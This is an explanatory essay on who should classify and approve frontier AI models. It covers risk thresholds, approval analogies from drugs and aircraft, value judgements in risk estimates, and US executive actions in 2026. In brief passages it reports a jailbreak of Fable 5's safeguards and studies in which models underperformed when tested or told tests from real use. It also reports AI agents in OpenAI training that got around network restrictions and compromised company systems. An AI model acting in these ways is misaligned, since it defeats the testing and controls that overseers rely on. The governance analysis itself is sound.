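# Who should classify and approve frontier AI models: expert councils, governments or industry

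## What is decided when a frontier model is classified or approved

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, though laws differ on where that threshold lies. Frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, so only a few companies build them. A model that can find software flaws for people who want to repair them can also find them for thieves. People therefore disagree about whether someone should have to approve a frontier model before the public can use it, and who that should be.

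### Testing, classifying and approving

Evaluation means testing a model's capabilities or safeguards. It provides evidence but is not itself a decision. Classification is a formal finding that a model belongs to a risk category that carries duties or restrictions. Approval is a decision to let a company release or use a model, where release without that decision would be unlawful or impossible in practice.

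Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron. To evaluate it, testers build copies of twenty corporate networks, and Heron breaks into thirteen of them without human help. This score alone is not enough to determine whether Heron is dangerous, because the copies may be easier to break into than real networks, or the testers may have missed a way of prompting Heron that would have let it break into all twenty.

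A body then compares the results with its written criteria and puts Heron in a "high cyber" category. This classification triggers safeguards, which require the company to protect Heron's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and to check the identity of anyone who wants help with hacking. The last step is the approval, in which an authority confirms that the safeguards work and permits release, at first only to firms that defend hospitals and power grids.

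Real cases do not always follow this sequence or include every part. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo that argues for mandatory vetting, that the directive was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's guardrails, and had alerted officials. The government in effect withdrew approval without first classifying the model, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

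### The steps that every scheme must fill

Whatever the institution, somebody has to do the following:

1. Scope: settle which models enter the scheme at all.
2. Evidence: run tests or check the developer's own, and collect whatever else bears on harm, such as records of how people misused earlier models.
3. Risk estimate: judge how likely and how severe the harm would be. Thirteen networks out of twenty is a capability. The risk also depends on who can get hold of Heron and what attackers can already do without it.
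4. Acceptable level: say how much risk is tolerable.
5. Legal act: permit, permit with conditions, refuse or suspend.
6. Review after release: follow incidents, test again and change the decision if necessary.

Setting the acceptable level of risk is probably the least developed of these. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Companies' own safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Some companies instead assess marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is reasonable to measure, but many small additions can add up to a large increase in risk without any single release appearing responsible.

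Several kinds of body could classify or approve frontier models. An expert council consists of specialists appointed for their knowledge, who either advise on classifications or make them. The executive means a minister, president, department or security agency. An independent regulator is a public body that makes binding decisions itself, at some distance from ministers. The developer could also decide alone, or an industry-funded body could decide. That body could be a self-regulatory organisation, which sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision, as FINRA does for US brokers, or a private evaluator with a government licence.

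Few schemes give every step to experts, government or industry alone. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, divides the steps between private auditors and the government. Auditors with a government licence would verify developers' safety claims. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The auditor would therefore supply the evidence and the risk estimate, while the Secretary would take the legal action. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to judge whether a model should be blocked before its public release.

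### Scope by training compute and by capability

Lawmakers have used the amount of computation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a proxy for its dangerous capabilities. They need a proxy because, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released. By then, someone may have stolen it or been harmed by it. Developers can estimate the computation before training starts, and outsiders can check it because training on that scale requires huge, expensive data centres. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2. The usual threshold in 2024 was 10^26 FLOP, which no model had then crossed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, had used the same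 threshold.

A compute threshold misses models that reach the same ability with less training compute. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives the example of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023 that scores higher on a standard multiple-choice test than Gopher, the best model of 2021, which has 280 billion parameters. The example is only suggestive, because parameter count is not training compute and a small model can train on a great deal of data. Developers can also raise performance by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from this and other techniques applied after the initial training, though bigger training runs still help. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals assume progress will continue to depend largely on compute, and would be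 much less compelling if it did not. The 2026 evidence supports that assumption in part, so a compute threshold is still useful but will miss some capable models.

Capability thresholds miss different models than compute thresholds do. Nobody tests for a dangerous ability that is left off the list, and a test can fail to bring out an ability that the model has. A scheme that relied on capability alone would also have to test every model to find the few that matter. Most proposals mix the two. Sexton would define frontier models by training volume and capability together, and Salvador would start from 10^26 FLOP but let the regulator include a smaller model with an unusual design.

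### "Certified Safe" and the model of drugs and aircraft

Salvador's *Certified Safe* is an early and unusually detailed plan for approving AI models. It defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US adopted this approach for drugs after a company sold a liquid medicine in 1937, mainly for children with strep throat, that killed more than 100 people. The company had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and it contained a poison found in antifreeze. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. Today a company takes a drug through several phases of trials, and FDA reviewers then have six to ten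 months to decide.

The plan borrows more from aircraft certification. The manufacturer of a new airliner and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) draw up a certification basis, which lists everything the design must satisfy in specific terms. For example, a twin-engine airliner must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 percent starting at 400 feet above the takeoff surface, and emergency lighting must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for novel design features. The Airbus A380 had 32 such conditions.

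In Salvador's version of this process for AI, a developer that plans to exceed the compute threshold notifies a new agency. A Board then takes charge of the project. Its members are independent machine-learning experts, agency officials and any consultants it requests. Before training, the developer must obtain authorisation, for which it submits the design, a timetable, its safety and security measures, and predictions of the model's capabilities at set points during training. If the model is far more capable than predicted, the Board can pause training. During training, the agency and the developer agree on a certification basis and on experiments to test each requirement in it. The developer performs the experiments, and the agency repeats a sample of them, perhaps without saying which. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a "model deployment card" that states where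 and how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. After release, the model is subject to repeat tests, incident reports and inspections, and the agency can revoke the certificate.

The plan does not list the requirements. Salvador remarks that a sufficient list would probably be longer than the whole report, and asks that each requirement have a test that reliably passes compliant models and fails the others. The comparison with aircraft is weakest here, because an engineer can measure a climb gradient, but nobody has an equally good measurement for "will not help a novice make a pathogen".

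The survey by Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, shows that such tests are still far off. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In other experiments, models performed below their ability when tested, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A test that finds no weaknesses also proves little, because testers with little time or access often overlook them.

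Whoever classifies a model may have to decide even when tests haven't shown whether it is dangerous. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The decision then depends on whether a model is presumed safe or dangerous when the evidence is inconclusive, and no experiment can settle which presumption to use.

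### Why a model is harder to approve

Some features of the industry favour approval. Salvador points out that there are few frontier models to review, that developers build them in much the same stages, and that an approval requirement gives companies a reason to share safety information they now keep to themselves. But frontier models also differ from drugs and aircraft in several ways that weigh against approval.

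A frontier model has no single purpose. The FDA approves a drug on evidence about particular illnesses, whereas the same model may serve hospitals, banks and schools, and a fault in it can spread to every product that depends on it. People also find uses and attach tools that no tester anticipated. To address this, *Certified Safe* proposes approving a model for a stated deployment environment. That seems workable for a model that only trusted employees will use, but much less so for a public chatbot that anyone can ask anything.

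Models also change during and after review. Under the plan, a developer that fine-tunes its model during the review must repeat a large sample of the tests. After approval, Salvador would let the developer fix newly discovered problems while the model stays in use, provided that it notifies the agency and, for significant changes, that some of the tests are run again. In 2024 he assumed a new generation of models every one to two years. By August 2026 Sexton was contrasting releases months apart with an FDA that can take years to act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles in the United States, concludes that approval regulation would need new legislation from Congress and that, even then, ordinary administrative procedure may prove too slow.

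A developer can use a model internally as soon as training ends, before any public release. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Requiring approval only at release does nothing about these systems, or about theft of the weights before then. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for authorisation before training, though Salvador still counts covert internal deployment among the main problems of enforcement.

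Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. Hosting sites can take the files down, but copies survive elsewhere, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. Review after release can then change very little, so the first decision has to be right. By contrast, a regulator could suspend a model that runs only on its developer's servers, much as the FAA grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in early 2024 until inspectors had checked them. Open models also limit what a regulator can achieve by blocking a closed one. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025, so an open model with the same ability might appear only months after a closed one was blocked.

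### Where the main jurisdictions stand in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places transparency, copyright and safety duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a scientific panel can send the European Commission a reasoned warning about a particular model. Britain tests models through its AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory powers. An expert body with a legal role is still only a proposal in both Britain and Australia. Bengio and colleagues class the second version of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025, as non-binding guidance. South Korea has passed a framework act with requirements for "high-impact" AI systems in critical sectors. California's SB 53 is a law on incident reporting and the transparency of developers' safety frameworks. At the federal level in the United States, Executive Order 14409 dates from June 2026, and developers voluntarily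 submit models for testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Sexton's August 2026 account, the White House makes the final decision on releases through executive orders and export controls.

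## Which parts of the decision are technical and which are political

Better evidence could settle some steps in classifying and approving a model, but not all. How many networks Heron can break into is a question of fact, even if the tests measure it poorly. How much risk the public should bear in exchange for a useful model depends on what people value, and two specialists who agree on every test result can still disagree about it. People tend to stress the questions of fact if they want experts to decide, and the questions of value if they want ministers to decide.

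### The case for letting experts decide

The argument for experts is that classification depends on technical facts, that specialists judge these facts better than others, and that a body insulated from politics can ignore short-term pressure.

Much of classification depends on technical facts. To place Heron in the "high cyber" category, someone has to judge how closely the copied networks resemble real ones and whether the testers prompted the model well. A minister could not judge either from a short briefing. Someone also has to define the category, which evidence alone cannot do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that reserves the "critical" level for models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a listed threat. A model that made an attack far cheaper would fall below this level if attackers could already carry out the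 attack without it. Specialists can tell whether a model fits the definition, but whether the definition is strict enough depends on how much one cares about cheaper attacks. Supporters of expert decision-making could reply that a legislature can write the definitions and leave experts to apply them. That seems workable, but they would be conceding that experts should not decide everything.

Specialists almost certainly judge the technical facts better than ministers do, but they may still judge them badly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. Most of the specialists also work for the companies under review. Hatheway (2026), in the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing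 power is in private hands and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An expert council would often have to choose between people with ties to developers and people with less experience of the best models. Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing resources and stable funding. A council could not rely on these institutes until somebody had funded and built them.

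Independence from ministers protects a body from some pressures. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments regulate the same companies on which they depend for their own operations and sometimes for investment and tax revenue. An independent body should be less likely to suspend a model without a systematic evaluation, as happened with Fable 5. But it can still be close to industry, because the people able to supervise a developer have often worked for one or later will. Independence does not guarantee action either. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers and had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

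### The case for letting ministers decide

Those who want the executive to decide argue that how much risk to accept is a value choice, that voters should be able to remove whoever imposes a risk on them, and that only the government sees the relevant intelligence and controls the remedies.

Chemical regulation shows why how much risk to accept is a value choice. US regulators had settled on an acceptable lifetime cancer risk of one in a million for chemicals that damage DNA, according to *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000). Toxicologists can estimate which dose produces that risk, but no experiment could show that one in a million is a better limit than one in 100,000. A House of Commons committee has likewise said that Government should decide what level of risk from AI is acceptable.

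Much of this choice currently rests with developers. Companies' safety frameworks followed commitments that 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes these frameworks as industry-led attempts to define the thresholds that would trigger safeguards or a pause. Under the framework with the "uniquely enable" test, the company weighs risks against benefits for every model below the critical level. Experts can still tell a minister what a given level of risk would mean in practice and whether the minister is being consistent. For example, a minister who accepts a 1% chance of a disaster from one model and refuses a 0.01% chance of the same disaster from a similar one has probably made a mistake.

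Elections are a weak check on decisions about AI models, because voters weigh many issues at once and can hardly punish a government for one bad release. A model can also harm people abroad, who have no vote. Even so, ministers are easier to remove than company executives. Hatheway treated Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks as a reminder that the public relies on the discretion of a few executives. Elected politicians can also stay responsible without deciding each case. If a legislature votes on the acceptable level of risk and an independent regulator applies it, voters know that the legislators are responsible for that level.

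The government does not have to make the risk estimate itself, even when some of the evidence is secret. An intelligence agency might know that a hostile group wants to attack a power grid and lacks only the skills that Heron would provide, but the government could give a few experts security clearance to see such evidence. The government also controls the remedies, such as export restrictions, police investigations and public warnings, but it could carry out a suspension that an independent body had ordered. Hatheway adds that a review by intelligence agencies would concentrate on national security and neglect matters such as privacy.

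Governments also miss things that developers see. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If OpenAI's staff needed two months, an outside agency would have little chance of noticing in time unless the company told it.

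### A simple rule for release

A short formula helps to separate the estimate of risk from the choice of how much to accept. Let p be the probability that releasing a model causes serious harm, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of withholding the model, including the benefits that its users would lose. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × H, whereas withholding it costs C for certain. The rule is to release the model if

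p × H < C, which is the same as p < C / H.

This is a simple case of what Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion. The criterion is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. Jeffrey's example is a person who wants to skate on a frozen lake and thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If skating is as good as getting wet is bad, the total is 4 − 1 = 3 for skating and 0 for staying on the shore, so the person should skate.

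Suppose withholding Heron would cost $0.5 billion and a serious attack with its help would cause $50 billion of damage. Withholding it is then worth the cost only if p, the probability of such an attack, is above 0.5 / 50, or 1%. A panel of experts estimates p at between 0.5% and 3%. Because that range includes values on both sides of 1%, the panel's estimate is not enough to decide the case.

The choice of limit could decide whether Heron is released. If officials put the cost of withholding it at $2 billion, because they care more about the hospitals and firms that would go without it, the limit rises to 4% and the rule favours release even at the top of the panel's range. If they put the cost at $0.2 billion, the limit falls to 0.4% and the rule favours withholding even at the bottom of that range.

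With the limit fixed at 1%, the decision depends on how to treat the uncertainty. Part of the range is above the limit and part is below, so an authority that presumes models dangerous would withhold Heron, while one that presumes them safe would release it. Someone who follows the formula strictly needs only the average of the range. If every value between 0.5% and 3% is equally likely, the average is 1.75% and the expected harm is $875 million, so they would withhold Heron. If the panel thinks the low values are much more likely, the average might be 0.9%, which is low enough to release it.

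A more cautious authority could ignore the probabilities and compare the worst outcomes. Releasing Heron would lose at most $50 billion and withholding it at most $0.5 billion, so the authority would withhold it even if p were one in a million. This is a simple version of the minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for cases where nobody can justify a probability. Jeffrey objects that the rule in effect assumes nature is an intelligent opponent who wants to hurt us. He accepts that extreme caution is sometimes right but does not explain when. His objection is weaker for Heron than for thin ice, because some of the people who might misuse Heron are intelligent opponents looking for the most damaging attack.

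### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. The developer and its customers gain most from a release, while the victim of an attack may be a hospital that never used the model. A release can satisfy the rule even if the people at risk get nothing from it and never agreed to it. Liability law could make the developer pay for some of the damage, but $50 billion may be more than a developer has.

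Irreversibility also matters, because the authority can release Heron later if withholding it was a mistake, but it cannot recall published weights. The rule compares only releasing and withholding, when the authority can often wait and learn more. Suppose that further tests would show whether p is 0.5% or 3%, that the panel thinks the two equally likely, and that the delay would cost $80 million. Releasing Heron now has an expected cost of $875 million, and withholding it permanently costs $500 million. If the authority tests first, it pays $80 million and then either releases Heron at an expected cost of $250 million or withholds it at a cost of $500 million. Testing first therefore has an average total cost of $455 million, the lowest of the three.

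The rule works worst for extreme harms. A 1% chance of losing $50 billion and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $5 trillion both have an expected cost of $0.5 billion, but many people would find the second far more worrying. Similarly, Jeffrey argues that a $1 bet at favourable odds is a good one for a person of moderate means, but a $1,000 bet at the same odds is not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of human extinction appears infinite even when its probability is negligible. If the severity is infinite, p × H is too, and the rule would forbid every release that carried any risk of extinction.

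*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" eases this problem. A developer following it does not have to multiply by infinity, but someone still has to decide how much expense is reasonable. Another approach is to draw red lines around outcomes that nobody may accept in exchange for benefits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign for clear and verifiable thresholds of this kind. A red line still requires a number, because no developer can prove that the probability of a forbidden outcome is exactly zero. Some political authority would have to decide what probability is low enough.

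### The argument from inductive risk

Some philosophers of science deny that the experts' job of estimating p is so easy to separate from the politicians' job of setting the limit. They point to inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question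 in that form.

Classifying a model is an acceptance of this kind. A panel that puts Heron in the "high cyber" category has decided that thirteen networks out of twenty is enough evidence, and a panel more worried about false alarms might have asked for more.

Douglas extends the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 had new, supposedly clearer standards but still disagreed, so they voted. An article about the vote described agreement among four of the seven as a consensus.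 After the 1990 count, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will probably miss some cancers, and the public may then be exposed to too much dioxin. Treating every borderline growth as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry will pay for unnecessary controls. Hiding each rat's dose would normally keep pathologists from foreseeing which way their errors would push regulation, but here they could tell which rats had received higher doses because the livers were visibly damaged. Douglas concludes that they had to consider which error was worse.

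The results also needed interpretation. The lowest dose caused no significant increase in tumours, which might mean there is a safe dose. But with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study was too small to detect an increase of 1%, which would matter greatly in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

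AI testing involves similar choices. Suppose that Heron had obtained an administrator's password in three of the seven networks it failed to break into before its time ran out. A strict tester would report thirteen successes and a lenient one sixteen, and neither would have misread the evidence. In Douglas's account, values help to decide how much evidence is enough but never count as evidence themselves, so testers may not report whatever they would like to be true. Values also matter little where there is hardly any doubt or where a mistake would have no effect outside the research. Her 1998 dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concludes that risk assessment cannot be called value-free and that the regulatory process has to change to reflect this.

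### Can experts report probabilities only?

Jeffrey replies to Rudner that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor vaccinating children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet vaccinating pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them, whereas a probability is useful to both. Similarly, a single estimate for Heron could help both a ministry considering a public release and a power company that wants to use the model for defence.

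Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% accepts the hypothesis that it is 2%, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He still counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that the view needed a satisfactory theory of probability and would be hard to put into practice.

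Douglas's more practical reply is that decision-makers never see the choices scientists make about borderline slides, so they cannot apply their own values to them. When a minister reads "0.5% to 3%", the testers have already decided what counts as a break-in, which failed runs to discard and which attackers to imagine. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers also make value judgements because they have to report their results in a particular form. If a panel may legally report only "low" or "high", for example, it has to choose one even if its estimate is a range that covers both.

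Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can systematically avoid such judgements by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. A reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the IPCC cannot avoid "translating" claims. Careful reporting clearly helps, since Heron's testers could publish both thirteen and sixteen. But five yes-or-no choices of this kind give 32 versions of the result, and somebody has to choose which ones appear in the summary that ministers read.

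Jeffrey's advice is therefore worth following where possible, because it leaves the limit, which is the largest value judgement, to people whom voters can hold responsible. The tests would still involve smaller value judgements, but politicians could guide those too, for example by instructing testers in advance to count a stolen administrator's password as a success. A body that has to classify models cannot follow Jeffrey completely, because it must give a verdict. A law could define the "high" category as any model with p above 1%, but the body would still have to decide whether a range of 0.5% to 3% meets the definition. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that rules move discretion to the people who define, measure and verify the trigger, rather than removing it.

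### How ministers and experts can avoid blame

Because the two kinds of judgement are hard to separate, ministers and experts can each pass responsibility to the other. A minister who releases Heron can claim to have followed the experts, although the panel gave only a range and the minister chose the limit. If an attack follows, the panel may be blamed for a decision it did not make. Experts can also attribute their own choices to "the science". If a panel claims that the evidence requires it to withhold Heron, it has added a limit of its own, because the test results don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Rudner thought that scientists who ignore their value judgements still make them, only haphazardly, and that objectivity requires being precise about them.

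Openness about values has a drawback. *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Douglas's work, warns that asking scientists to weigh social consequences invites even more politicisation of their advice. The review points out that her hypothetical air pollution case is easy because the remedy is cheap, so politicians would probably act anyway, and asks what an adviser should do when the remedy is expensive and creates winners and losers. In Heron's case, the remedy is expensive. If a panel's own values visibly affect its findings, ministers have a reason to appoint people who share theirs and dismiss those who don't. This is a good argument for giving the panel its values from outside, through published instructions, rather than pretending that it has none.

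*Who Can Say No?* proposes a way to make blame harder to shift. Its central claim is that people lose control of AI by delegating one decision after another until nobody can refuse. It defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to make a difference, and who answer for failing to do so. The paper therefore asks developers, governments and other users of AI to state publicly who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer needs a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested or an admission that nobody has.

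To support these answers, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor with authority to stop certain actions. They also propose publishing how long each generation of models took to build and how long it took to check. They want a record of each important decision, written before anyone acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still undo the decision, and, later, what happened. If someone overrode a warning, the record would name them. For Heron, the panel could sign the estimate of 0.5% to 3% and its assumptions, and the minister could sign the 1% limit and the decision to release the model even though part of the estimated range was above that limit.

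On its own, a record only makes people explain themselves. The paper calls this answerability and distinguishes it from accountability, which also requires that a bad explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. The proposal is untested, and three of the paper's authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. The appendix lists fifty older mechanisms, from juries to aircraft flight recorders, but the paper describes them as "principles, not proof".

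Naming one person as responsible could also make decisions too cautious. The paper gives the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. An official who approved Heron's release would be blamed for an attack, but one who withheld it would probably not be blamed for the benefits that hospitals and firms lost. The paper proposes judging the official on whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the objections in writing, regardless of the outcome. According to the paper, this would reduce the problem but not solve it.

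## Decision by the executive: the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government kept most intended users from accessing new models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Secretary ordered the first restriction under export law, and White House officials asked for the second. President Trump had signed an executive order on testing such models at the start of the month, but the agencies had not yet set up the testing scheme. No expert council or independent regulator mediated between the officials and the developers, so the two cases show fairly directly how an executive decides on its own.

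### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Most of the order concerns defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against cyberattack. Section 3, which deals with frontier models, gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework for early access.

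The test covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies that must set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" include the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. The NSA's Director makes that determination after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and others. Read strictly, this means that the Director sets the threshold, but it leaves open which official applies it to a particular model. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that the final determination belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

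The order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It also sets no compute threshold. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model". A developer cannot tell from the text whether a model in training will count, and has to ask.

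Under the voluntary framework, a developer can put that question to the government, give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. Public release may come weeks later, and the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases. The order also doesn't list the possible results of a review, so it is unclear what happens if testers find something alarming on the last day. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

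Subsection 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. Section 5 expressly preserves any powers officials have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The NSA can assess any model it can obtain, including one already on sale. But the order does not give the agency the right to demand an unreleased model, and classification alone does not oblige the developer to do anything. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that sensitive details of frontier models, once collected in federal systems,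 could become a target for attackers.

The framework was due by 1 August. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, wrote on 5 August that the White House intended to keep it secret. Her article, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), also mentions reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Secrecy about testing methods is normal in this field, since a published test of hacking ability would help people train for it. But for decades the US government has published the thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants it to do the same for frontier models.

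### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. The dispute was about whether people could get Mythos's abilities out of Fable.

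Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, raised the concern. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, as Anthropic later confirmed. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not discuss the details.

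The account of Friday's events also comes largely from unnamed people. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

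Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

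Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it inform a company that a particular export needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors bound for China, without publishing them, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

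Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend that far. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would create the power over remote access that the letter relies on. A regulation about particular countries' intelligence services is also a strange basis for a rule against all foreigners. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

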